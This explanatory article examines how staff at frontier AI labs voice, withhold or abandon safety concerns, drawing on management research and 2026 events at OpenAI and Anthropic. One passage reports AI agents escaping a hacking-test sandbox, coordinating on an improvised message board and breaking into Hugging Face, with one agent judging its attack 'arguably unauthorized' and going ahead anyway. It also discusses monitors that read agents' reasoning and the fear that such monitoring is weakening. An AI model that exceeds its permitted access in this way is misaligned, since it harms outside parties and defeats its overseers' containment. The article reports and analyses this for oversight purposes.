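# How staff at frontier AI companies take part in safety debates, and what limits their voice

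## Who the staff are and what they argue about

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The labs mentioned most often are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and whose founders left OpenAI in 2021; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab. Their staff argue, mostly among themselves, about how dangerous the next model will be, how fast to build it and who should get to use it. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi quotes a guess by Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, that the 1,386 people who signed a 2026 petition on the pace of AI development made up about 8 to 10 percent of all frontier lab employees. If she was right, frontier labs employed only about 14,000 to 17,000 people in total.

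Researchers devise training methods and run experiments. Engineers build the computing clusters, the training software and the products. Security staff guard the systems and the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Policy staff deal with governments and help write the rules for customers. Some safety staff test models for dangerous abilities, some study alignment (whether a model pursues what its developers intend), and some watch for misuse after release. When OpenAI set up a safety committee on its board in May 2024, it listed separate heads for preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Companies also move staff and duties between teams. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks, in August 2026 and gave its duties to other groups, according to the AI-written summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team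 Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Anthropic moved dozens of employees into safety work that year, with more than 100 to follow, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*.

Each of these people sees only part of what happens at the lab. A researcher on a training run can read what the model wrote while it worked. A security engineer sees odd network traffic but may never open a transcript, and someone in policy may know what the firm promised a ministry but not the latest test scores. Labs also restrict access to information on purpose, to prevent leaks. Anthropic's (2023) Responsible Scaling Policy page lists planned security measures that include several clearance levels and role-based permissions, which cover training techniques as well as weights.

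The gaps mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, on isolated virtual computers and with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents (copies of a model that work through tasks on their own) reached the internet, shared discoveries on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mainly looking for solutions to their test tasks. OpenAI noticed on July 19, about a week after the break-in, and disclosed its part on July 21. An internal team had seen message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the board or understand what it meant.

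### From training run to release

OpenAI was preparing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, that same summer. The process leading to Astra's release shows fairly well where an employee can object and who decides afterwards.

Staff can first object when the company is planning what to train, how much computing power to use and how to contain the model. Objections are easiest to act on at this stage, because nobody has yet spent the money or promised a launch, but leadership decides. In August OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training that scores each of a model's attempts and shifts the model towards whatever scores well) for two weeks and held back its largest planned run, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By late September the company argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to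 produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of this kind. It was still working on the rules for that.

Staff may next dispute the test results, including whether the tests were hard enough, what a score means, and what nobody thought to test. OpenAI judges the results against its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Under OpenAI's, the company may not deploy a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model rated Critical needs safeguards even during development. In August OpenAI thought that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. On September 1, after further tests, it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*, reporting that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown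 security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, conducts the internal safety review. It reads one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, judges the remaining risk and advises on whether to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Leadership then decides whether to approve or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which sits above leadership, can delay a release while safety concerns remain open, according to OpenAI's *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025). OpenAI released Astra on September 3, so an employee who first learned of the Critical rating from the public announcement had two days to object.

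At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval to the firm's risk reports, then share them with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to temper the power of shareholders. This account comes from Conservative Free Press' *Trillion-Dollar Gamble on AI Doom*, which is not a strong source. Anthropic records that since April 2026 the trust can request outside review of the reports and must approve the choice of reviewers. Neither firm's arrangement gives ordinary staff a vote. When Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

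After a model's release, staff write the terms of use. OpenAI's platform safety teams define the usage policies, monitor what customers do and act against violations. In a 2026 revision of its rules, Anthropic banned tracking people without their consent and using Claude to develop control software for weapons, including drones, according to Yeniçağ's *Anthropic'ten radikal adım*. Most employees have less influence over customer contracts. Executives negotiate the large ones, often in confidence, and an engineer may learn of a military deal from the news.

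### What an employee can do with a concern

Voice is an attempt by staff to change what their company does by speaking to people who could change it. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI until the autumn of 2026, says he warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think (*OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, The Indian Express, 2026).

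Silence means withholding a concern or an idea that one could express. It leaves no record, so the examples rest on testimony. After they were dismissed, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. The missed signs of May 2026 appear to be a different kind of failure. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the team that saw the signs held back; the people dealing with the outage either did not receive the information or did not take it in.

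Exit means leaving the firm, either quietly or with a public explanation. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and explained why in posts that reached more than 100 million people, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

Participation means taking part in a discussion, whether or not it affects a decision. In a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI's research leaders say that safety debates, "often spirited and highly critical", happen there every day. Deliberation means that people with the relevant information exchange reasons that can still change a decision. A lab can therefore have a lot of participation but very little deliberation. The Safety Advisory Group's review of Astra was deliberation if its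 advice could still have stopped the launch, but outsiders have no way to check whether it could.

Whistleblowing means taking a concern to an outside authority or the public. An engineer who tells the head of research that a safety test was too easy is using voice, but telling a regulator would be whistleblowing. The distinction is less clear when a lab invites outsiders in. At OpenAI's request, the Hugging Face incident was investigated by METR, a third-party evaluator (an outside organisation that tests a lab's models or examines its safety practices). Korbak was METR's main technical contact. He says that talking to METR was his job, while OpenAI says that he and his colleagues mishandled sensitive information.

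### Why their views might count

The usual case for listening to staff begins with the evidence they can see and outsiders can't. In late July 2026 outsiders were trying to work out from news reports and a published policy whether the model behind the Hugging Face break-in had already reached the Critical level. The general counsel of Encode AI, an advocacy group, thought it appeared to have, and so did Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog. OpenAI did not respond to specific questions, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* (2026). Five weeks later the company called Astra the first model to receive the rating, so it had not given it to the July model. People inside could compare that judgment with test results that the critics did not have. Even the investigators OpenAI invited were limited in what they could review. Fortune's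 *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to examine only July 7 to July 13, which excluded the warning signs of May.

Some employees also have bargaining power because they are hard to replace. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. He has an obvious interest in this story, and thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a motive to cite such practices, which would make the signal look stronger than it is. Scarcity also did not stop OpenAI from dismissing three well-known safety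 researchers at once.

### The subjects in dispute

The petition whose signers Wang counted asked the US government to pace AI development, and 394 of those signers worked at OpenAI. Opinion on this does not split neatly between staff and bosses. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent, and in the same post defended his employer as trying its best. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* presents these remarks alongside the standard reply, given by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that America cannot pause because China will not. Much depends on whether one lab slowing down makes the world safer or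 only lets another lab take the lead. People who fear the second outcome tend to want governments to slow every lab.

Monitorability is how far people can follow what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes out. In the July transcripts, one agent wrote that its attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed that against its goal. Someone reading along could have stepped in. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through a new monitoring system, in which other models examine an agent's reasoning and tool use. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This was an easy test because OpenAI had already studied the incident, but the margin is large.

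Korbak had worked on finding the cause of a drop in monitorability in Astra-class models, so the worry is that monitoring is becoming less effective. OpenAI's leaders say that they share the aim and that it needs a commitment from the whole industry. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports that on November 30 the company proposed requiring developers to demonstrate monitorability before they pass a first capability threshold. That leaves open what a lab should do with a model that is more capable but harder to monitor before its rivals have agreed to any commitment.

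Arguments about military use concern which weapons and surveillance work a lab should support, and whether the company or an elected government should set the limits. Anthropic's clash with the US Department of War is the main example. Amodei counts it among the decisions that show the company's principles, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that it hurt the company substantially. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, though the company still expanded its business with civilian parts of the federal government.

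Advertising raises a more ordinary worry. People tell chatbots about their health, debts and marriages, and a firm that sells ads beside those conversations might let the income shape the answers. The argument for advertising is that it can pay for free access.

One dispute is over which outsiders check the labs and how much they get to see. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's pledge to embed independent evaluators with the same access as employees. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose access depends on what each evaluation needs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California sued OpenAI at about the same time, and the state's attorney general blamed an internal culture that puts growth and speed above safety. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi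 welcomes the evaluator agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

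## Why staff raise concerns, keep silent or stop taking part

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The terms exit and voice come from the economist Albert Hirschman, who asked in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) how firms, parties and states find out that they are declining and recover. Unhappy customers or members can leave (exit), which alerts the people in charge, or stay and complain (voice). Hirschman was mainly interested in how each response affects the other.

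Hirschman wanted to explain why Nigeria's railway served shippers badly even though competition from trucks should have forced it to improve. He reasoned that the shippers who cared most about service had moved to trucks. The railway could fall back on public money, so the lost revenue barely hurt it, and its managers no longer heard from the customers who would have complained loudest. He argued more generally that when exit is easy, people put less effort into voice, and those who care most about quality tend to leave first.

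However, Hirschman also argued in the same book that managers find a complaint harder to ignore when the person making it could credibly leave. Loyalty, by which he meant attachment to the organisation, delays exit and leaves more time for voice.

Well-known AI researchers can usually find work at a rival lab. On Hirschman's account, this should make managers listen to them more carefully, but also make the researchers quicker to leave. Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI and started a competitor, look a bit like the railway's most demanding customers, who switched to trucks, though nobody can say how much the founders would have changed OpenAI by staying. Unlike a shipper who escapes bad trains by switching to trucks, a researcher who thinks that a lab's models endanger everyone is still in danger after she resigns. Hirschman argued that nobody can fully exit from an organisation that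 produces a public harm, which gives a member some reason to stay and fight, or to leave and keep criticising from outside.

### What people hold back at work

Many employees stay in their jobs without raising their concerns. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees about concerns they had kept from their superiors. The interviewees were part-time MBA students at a large urban university, and most worked in fields such as finance, consulting and advertising. Thirty-four of the 40 recalled at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise something important. Only about half were generally comfortable raising problems with people above them.

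Most interviewees gave several reasons for their silence. Of the 40 interviewed, twelve feared that others would see them as troublemakers, complainers or tattletales, eleven feared damaging a relationship, ten thought that speaking would make no difference, and nine feared retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion. The ranking means little with numbers this small and close, but interviewees mentioned fear for their standing among colleagues at least as often as fear of formal punishment.

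Milliken and colleagues suggest why being labeled a troublemaker can do an employee so much harm. People begin to hear even her innocent questions as attacks. They trust her less and leave her out of discussions, so she has trouble getting the help she needs to do her job. Her work gets worse, which seems to confirm the label. This can happen without a manager punishing anyone. The researchers built this speculative model from their interviews and did not follow anyone through the whole sequence.

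Among the people who could speak only about some subjects, most could discuss particular tasks and projects but not wider concerns about the organisation. Similarly, a researcher at an AI lab may find it easy to report a bug in a safety test but hard to say that the launch date is reckless. Of the 34 people who had kept silent, 26 indicated that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uneasy about raising it, so a whole team can know about a problem that its senior managers have never heard of.

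Amy Edmondson, a management scholar at Harvard, studied why some teams talk about their mistakes and others hide them. She attributes the difference to psychological safety, a team's shared belief that members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error or disagreeing, without being punished. In a study of hospital teams, one nurse said that staff were never afraid to tell the nurse manager about a mistake, while a nurse on another team in the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!"

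*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999), the study that made the idea well known, surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at an office furniture maker with about 5,000 employees. Members rated statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team". They also rated how often their team sought feedback, tested its assumptions and looked for better ways to work, which Edmondson calls learning behaviour. Two or three managers from outside each team, who received its work, also rated its learning and performance.

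In Edmondson's study, the correlation between psychological safety and learning behaviour was 0.80 when team members rated both, and 0.60 when managers outside the team rated the learning. The lower figure is more convincing, because people who feel good about their team may rate it highly on everything. Teams that reported more learning also got better performance ratings from the outside managers. Psychological safety no longer predicted performance once Edmondson controlled for learning, which suggests that it improves performance by encouraging learning. The data are correlational, however, and success may instead make teams feel safer.

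Psychological safety also differed a good deal between teams in the same company. OpenAI's research leaders describe highly critical daily debates, while the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed describe frightened former colleagues. Both accounts could be right about different teams.

People also bring rules about speaking up with them. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, used interviews and surveys across four studies to identify beliefs that people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or improper. These beliefs helped to predict silence even after the researchers had allowed for other known causes, and they held back even suggestions that would have helped the company. Agility Visual's *Speaking upward is referred to as “voice*, a vendor's page, lists five of them:

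- Whoever designed a procedure will take a suggested change as an insult.
- You need solid data or a solution before you raise a problem.
- Don't go over your boss's head.
- Don't embarrass your boss in front of the group.
- Speaking up will hurt your career.

Expecting staff to have solid data before they raise a concern could be especially harmful at an AI lab. Early signs that a model is misbehaving are often a few odd transcripts, and turning them into solid evidence may take weeks of work and a share of the computing budget. An employee who waits for that evidence may not have it until the training run is over. The employee may not experience this as fear. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson's observation that silence sometimes comes from "a sense of inappropriateness" instead.

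Later tests of these beliefs gave mixed results. In *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, Glassenberg (2012) found that they generally stayed stable when he primed people to feel anger or fear, so they seem to be more than a passing mood. In *Managing Insidious Barriers to Upward Communication in Organizations*, Starbuck (2016) tested them on 1,032 employees of an investment firm. When supervisors rated how much their staff spoke up, only two of his tests gave significant results. The beliefs may predict people's reports of their own silence better than they predict supervisors' ratings.

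Detert and Treviño interviewed 89 people at a large high-tech company, probably the closest match to an AI lab among these workplaces. According to Psych Safety's *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, they found that leaders two to five levels above an employee also affect whether she thinks it is safe to speak. Employees with a kind team lead may still keep silent if they have seen the head of research lose his temper.

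### Fear and futility

Most of this research is about fear, the belief that speaking up will harm the speaker. People can also keep quiet out of futility, the belief that speaking up will change nothing. A person may feel one without the other.

Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan pooled the results of earlier studies of voice and silence in a meta-analysis, *Distinguishing voice and silence at work* (2021). It covered 162 papers, according to Psych Safety, which summarises research on speaking up. The correlation between voice and silence was only about −0.15. It would have been close to −1 if silence were simply the absence of voice. Someone may raise ten concerns in a month and still withhold the one that frightens her, while a colleague may say nothing because he has nothing to say.

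How much people spoke depended more on whether they thought it would have an effect, and how much they withheld depended more on whether they felt safe, though both beliefs affected both behaviours. The researchers found the same pattern when they followed a group of employees over six months.

Edmondson proposed in 1999 that people will reveal an error if they believe that their team won't reject them and that it can do something useful with the information. In her summary, she plays down the second condition, because belief in the team's ability did not help predict learning beyond psychological safety when members rated their own learning. It did help when outside managers did the rating. Her survey also covered only whether the team was capable, and a lab researcher might trust her team completely but doubt that anyone above it will act.

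A low position in the hierarchy can produce both beliefs, since a junior employee is easy to punish and easy to ignore. In a laboratory experiment and two surveys, Morrison, See and Pan found that feeling powerless plays a key role in silence, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up*. IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?* adds that the effect is much smaller when people think their supervisor is open to input. Good pay and education may not make staff much more likely to speak up. Detert, Burris and Harrison surveyed 439 full-time employees and found no difference in withholding by gender, education or income, according to someselectedstories, in *[HBR Takeaways] Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence*.

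Fear of speaking up and the belief that it is futile need different remedies. Managers can reduce fear by protecting people who speak, letting them do it anonymously and reacting calmly to bad news. The industrial psychologists' society SIOP reviews this evidence in *The Bridge* and reports that trust lowers the risk people perceive, while employees tend to speak up less after a supervisor has been hostile. These measures don't address futility, because staff will realise that even a safe, anonymous form is useless if nobody reads it. A company also has to give the concern to someone with the authority to act and let staff see the result.

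Korbak says he spent months warning OpenAI about monitoring. If he did, fear did not stop him from speaking up, at least at first. His later dismissal could still have a chilling effect by frightening colleagues who had never sent a warning.

### An illustrative example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how an employee who is not especially timid can stop raising concerns. Suppose she values the time and strain of raising a concern at -3 units, and having managers heed it at 10. She begins with no idea whether they will, so she puts the chance at 1/2. After each attempt, she updates this estimate with a standard formula from probability theory, (concerns heeded + 1) / (concerns raised + 2). If managers ignore every concern, her estimate after n attempts is 1/(n+2).

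She speaks when 10 times the estimated chance is greater than 3.

| What happened before | Chance of a hearing | Expected value | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1/2 | 5 | 3 | Speak |
| One concern ignored | 1/3 | 3.3 | 3 | Speak |
| Two concerns ignored | 1/4 | 2.5 | 3 | Keep silent |
| One heeded, two ignored | 2/5 | 4 | 3 | Speak |

An employee might raise two safety concerns, get no answer to either, and keep the third to herself. Nobody has threatened her, and she may care about the third as much as the first. Her manager might take her silence to mean that the problem has gone away.

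If managers heed only her first concern, she will speak five times before she stops, compared with twice if they heed none. For her to speak a third time, at least one of her first two attempts has to succeed.

In the same calculation, fear increases the downside of speaking. If she expects a bad reaction and the downside is therefore 6, she never starts, even though she still thinks she has a one-half chance of being heard. If the company lowers the downside to 1, she will keep going through eight ignored attempts. Making it easier to speak therefore delays her silence, but doesn't prevent it if nobody ever listens.

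The value a person places on a hearing also matters, and it may vary widely within a lab. Someone who thinks a concern bears on a possible catastrophe might value a hearing at 100, and would then tolerate 32 ignored attempts if the burden of each stayed at its original level. Someone else may notice that the whole world shares the benefit of a safer model while she alone bears the burden of speaking up, and value her own share of the benefit at less than 10.

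The employee in the table considers only her next attempt. If she expects to stay, a third attempt is also somewhat useful as a test, because a good response would make later attempts worthwhile. With these numbers, the third attempt is worth making if she expects more than two later occasions to speak. If she expects exactly two, she is equally well off speaking or keeping silent. People who expect to leave soon have less reason to run the test, so this is another way easy exit can weaken voice.

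Milliken and colleagues compare the choice between speaking up and staying silent to an expected-value calculation, but warn that this leaves out emotion. Frightened people more readily remember things that went badly, so they may overestimate the danger of speaking up. Staff may also learn from watching a colleague, in which case a single ignored memo can make a whole team less hopeful that raising a concern will make a difference.

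A person may also wait to see how many others have spoken first, which models of collective action treat as a threshold for joining.

### Fatigue, workload and the manager's reply

The example keeps the downside of speaking at 3 every time, but the downside probably grows. Researchers distinguish suggesting an improvement from warning about a problem. Psych Safety, summarising a 2023 review of the field by Elizabeth Morrison, reports that people who make suggestions feel more pride and people who give warnings feel more anxious. Safety staff spend much of their time giving warnings. The fifth warning may also be harder to give than the first because colleagues have begun to lose patience.

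Staying silent is also linked to burnout. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* combines 84 studies with 34,975 participants and reports a correlation of 0.36 between burnout and more silence or less voice. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan found that burnout was more strongly linked to silence than to voice. Keeping a worry to oneself is tiring, and exhausted people may not have the energy to raise it, so silence and burnout could make each other worse.

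A person may eventually stop taking part altogether. One man who worked in information systems told Milliken and colleagues that he had raised a concern about some policies and was told he was becoming a troublemaker. He then went into what he called "a detached mode" and became a yes-man. The researchers suggest that repeated futility may teach people a general helplessness, so that they keep quiet even on subjects where managers would have listened. People who withdraw in this way may still attend meetings, so a head count would record them as participants.

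Staff may also stop taking part because they are too busy, even if they aren't discouraged. Reading a colleague's risk analysis, checking a suspicious transcript and writing a clear memo all take hours that a researcher could spend on her next experiment, for which she is more likely to get credit. Edmondson points out that learning behaviour takes time and may produce nothing. Two teams that had agreed to join her study kept saying they wanted to take part but never returned their surveys, which they blamed on busy schedules.

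Protected time, meaning hours that managers set aside for this work and don't quietly take back, would make it easier for staff to take part in safety debates, though this is an inference. Edmondson found that teams with more "context support", which includes adequate resources, information and rewards, reported more psychological safety and more confidence in their own ability. She did not run an experiment in which some teams got free hours and others didn't. Protected time also doesn't stop staff from concluding that speaking up is futile. A researcher who spends every Friday writing memos that go unanswered will reach that conclusion sooner than her colleagues.

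Managers' replies affect how likely employees think they are to be heard. In the example, every concern is either heeded or ignored, but a manager can also take a concern seriously and decide against it. If she explains why, the employee at least learns that someone weighed the argument. King (2015) studied this in *Voice Resilience*, hypothesizing that a specific and considerate explanation for a refusal would affect how safe and effective people think it is to speak up.

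If every refusal is warm and detailed but no decision ever changes, staff will eventually stop treating the replies as evidence of anything. When an employee raises a concern about a safety test, a manager could usefully reply that the launch will go ahead, explain why, and name the test result that would stop it. The employee could then look for that result, and she would have a fair complaint if she found it and the launch went ahead anyway.

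A lab with thousands of staff can't answer every message in full. It might do better to promise full replies to a few serious concerns than to invite everyone's views and leave most unanswered, because each unanswered message lowers the sender's expectation that speaking up will achieve anything.

### From other workplaces to AI labs

None of these studies measures silence at a frontier lab. The finding that 34 of 40 MBA students had once held something back can't be used to estimate how many of Anthropic's staff are doing so. The students were fairly young, with an average of four years in their jobs, and they described past events from memory. Edmondson's main survey covered a single furniture maker in the 1990s. Many studies have been done in hospitals, but *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* concludes that most explain little of the theory behind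 what they measure.

Concerns at AI labs can be harder to confirm than a mistake such as a nurse giving the wrong dose. A researcher who thinks next year's model will deceive its monitors is making a forecast, and a manager can disagree with her in good faith. This makes it harder to tell suppression from an ordinary difference of opinion. Many lab staff took the job because they worry about AI, which could make them readier to speak up than people who took their jobs for other reasons. But their shares may be worth a lot of money, and secrecy limits whom they can consult before they speak.

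The older research is more useful for suggesting causes to look for. People in many industries soften bad news for their bosses, and AI researchers probably do too. A good survey of a lab would include separate questions on whether staff think it is safe to raise a concern and whether they think doing so would have any effect. Someone outside the lab would collect the answers, which would be reported by team because an average could hide a few frightened groups.

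### What staff tell outside reviewers

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) expect that some staff would withhold or alter information if independent reviewers checked whether a lab follows its own safety framework. Staff may fear retaliation from managers or peers, think that disclosure will change nothing, or want to protect their pay. They may also worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement or creating legal trouble for the company, because a record that staff knew about a danger and the company did nothing could help prove negligence. The evidence comes largely from auditing and other industries, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it happens at labs.

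Homewood and colleagues note that employees sometimes tell reviewers things they have not told senior management. This may be because an employee who has given up on her managers after two attempts, as in the example, has no such history with the reviewer, so her estimate may start again at one half. It will fall again if the review changes nothing.

To make staff more candid, they recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews that people can trust to be anonymous, whistleblower protection, and clear instructions about what staff should share and what their confidentiality agreements cover. Clear instructions seem especially relevant after OpenAI's dispute with Korbak over his dealings with METR, since employees who followed the dispute may want written permission before they answer a reviewer's question.

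Some of the paper's other advice could make staff less candid. To reduce security risks, Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies track which files reviewers open and escort them around the building. To keep costs down, they suggest that an internal liaison coordinate the review. These measures are reasonable for a firm with busy staff and valuable model weights, but they also make it harder for an engineer to talk to a reviewer without her employer finding out. On a team of five, managers may guess who talked even if the notes don't name anyone.

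Even with anonymity, staff may also wonder whether the review will matter. In the most modest version the paper describes, the company publicly acknowledges that a review took place but does not delay any action because of it. In the most demanding version, the company holds back certain actions until it complies in key areas, which gives employees far more reason to risk an honest interview. They would also want to know how widely their accounts can be shared, given limits such as those on what Apollo Research may publish from its conversations with OpenAI's staff.

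Homewood and colleagues also propose paying bonuses for compliance, which seems risky. They cite a study in which employees were more willing to be dishonest as a group when they shared a reward, and warn that a model's release or a rise in the company's value might act as such a reward. A bonus that depends on a clean review would give the whole team another reason to keep quiet. Rewarding people for reporting failures, including their own, would be safer.

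## Company chat, staff meetings and private groups

Employees usually discuss a concern with colleagues before it reaches an outside reviewer. Much of this happens in informal forums, which have no written procedure and where nobody is obliged to answer. An employee who thinks a launch date is reckless has to decide whether to tell the whole company, the chief executive or a small group of friends. The table gives the usual arrangement for each forum, though access varies between companies.

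| Forum | Who can read or hear it | Who can reply | Does management hear it? | What record remains | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open chat channel | Most or all staff | Anyone who can read it | Yes, if an executive reads the channel | Searchable messages, sometimes for years | Testing an argument on people who may disagree |
| All-staff meeting | Whoever attends | The few who get to ask a question | Yes, immediately | Notes or a recording | Getting an executive to answer in front of everyone |
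| Circulated memo | The people the author picks, and anyone they forward it to | Recipients | If the author sends it to them | The document and its copies | A long argument with evidence |
| Message board or mailing list | Subscribers and moderators | Subscribers | Sometimes | An archive | Finding people in other teams with the same worry |
| Encrypted group chat | Invited members | Members | Only if a member passes it on | Often little, since messages can delete themselves | Admitting doubts and finding out who shares them |
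| Private dinner | Guests | Guests | Only if a guest passes it on | What the guests remember | Building trust, including between rival firms |

### Google's message boards

Google had large internal forums long before today's AI start-ups existed. In 2019, Business Insider described thousands of message boards at the company, which were email lists for particular topics or groups. Each had one main moderator, who moderated it on top of a full-time job. Employees argued on the lists about social issues and politics as well as their work.

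Google first wrote explicit rules for these discussions when it had about 80,000 employees, according to 9to5Google. Staff could face discipline for attacking colleagues, and the rules also covered trolling. Employees or volunteer moderators could flag a post for human resources to review.

In August 2019 Google went further and told staff to "avoid controversies that are disruptive to the workplace" (Engadget, 2019). It also objected to "a raging debate over politics or the latest news story", as quoted in *Google Cracks Down on Internal Political Debates* (Morris, 2019). The company was building a tool for flagging posts and hiring or assigning a team of moderators, according to *Google Doesn’t Want Staff Debating Politics at Work Anymore* (Bloomberg Law, 2019). A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the guidelines applied to all internal conversations as well as the mailing lists. Later that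 year Google cut its all-staff meetings, where employees had been able to question the founders, from weekly to monthly.

Rules against insults may bring in people who would otherwise avoid a nasty argument. A rule against disruptive politics is harder to apply to AI safety. Whether to sell a model to an army is a political question, but it also concerns what the product is for, and the engineers who build it may know relevant facts. Employees had to guess whether a subject counted as disruptive. They also had to guess what would happen if it did, because Google told Business Insider that it had no set consequences for breaking the guidelines, and people who value their jobs will probably guess cautiously.

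### Open channels at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI labs now hold much of this discussion on Slack, a workplace messaging program organized into channels. Anthropic gives every employee a personal channel, called a notebook, that is open to colleagues, according to Digital Today, citing a podcast interview with Amol Avasare, the company's head of growth. People post about what they are working on and thinking about, much as they would on social media. Avasare encourages staff to "argue with Dario", meaning Amodei, who answers questions in his own channel.

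Someone close to Amodei gives a similar account in *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*, a newspaper profile from the summer of 2026: "You can basically have an argument with him in Slack". Executives and friends of the chief executive have reasons to flatter him, but the practice is probably real, because thousands of employees could contradict a false description of their own company chat. Still, a head of growth may find it easier to argue with him than a new recruit does.

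Each employee sees only part of what happens at a lab, and open channels could help them put the parts together. A researcher might post an odd transcript, and a security engineer who has seen the matching network traffic might recognise it. This works only if the engineer reads that channel, which is harder to ensure as the company grows. Anthropic grew from about 2,500 employees in February 2026 to more than 5,000 by November. If 5,000 people each wrote one note a day that took half a minute to read, reading a day's notes would take about 42 hours. Even with a lot of internal discussion, a company can fail to get a fact to the people who need it, as OpenAI did with the warning signs of May 2026.

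Amodei himself preferred closed channels when he worked at OpenAI. Staff there were used to sharing their work in companywide Slack channels and a single code repository open to everyone. His safety team, and later the team he ran that built GPT-3, kept many of their channels and repositories private, two people told the newspaper. He worried that some research was dangerous simply if it became widely known, and that foreign governments might steal it. These are serious reasons for secrecy, but it prevented colleagues outside the team from checking its reasoning and caused tension. One former OpenAI leader, speaking of the team's caution over a deal with Microsoft, said that it "felt like a priesthood".

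Some of the clearest evidence that open argument can affect an executive at OpenAI comes from a dispute over political donations. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise unlimited sums) that opposes AI regulation, and planned to give another $25 million. Employees took their objections to the company's global affairs team. At a tense meeting in May 2026, they pressed the team's head, Chris Lehane, to clarify OpenAI's connection to the fund, one of them told Transformer (*OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*).

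On June 1, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, previewed a public statement for staff, according to *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal Slack messages. In the statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, OpenAI wrote that it had given nothing to any super PAC and that employees who donate speak only for themselves. This seems to have reassured some staff.

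Others kept objecting, arguing on Slack that the donations were damaging OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to Anthropic, according to Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026), an Arabic summary of Lovely's report. By early October Brockman had dropped the second donation. He called the fund a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026).

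Staff probably made a difference, since the public statement came soon after they met with Lehane, and Brockman himself cited the effect inside the company. But the change took months, and the first $25 million had already been given. The donation Brockman gave up was also a personal one, so dropping it cost OpenAI nothing. The same pressure might achieve much less if staff wanted to delay a model, because that would cost the company a great deal.

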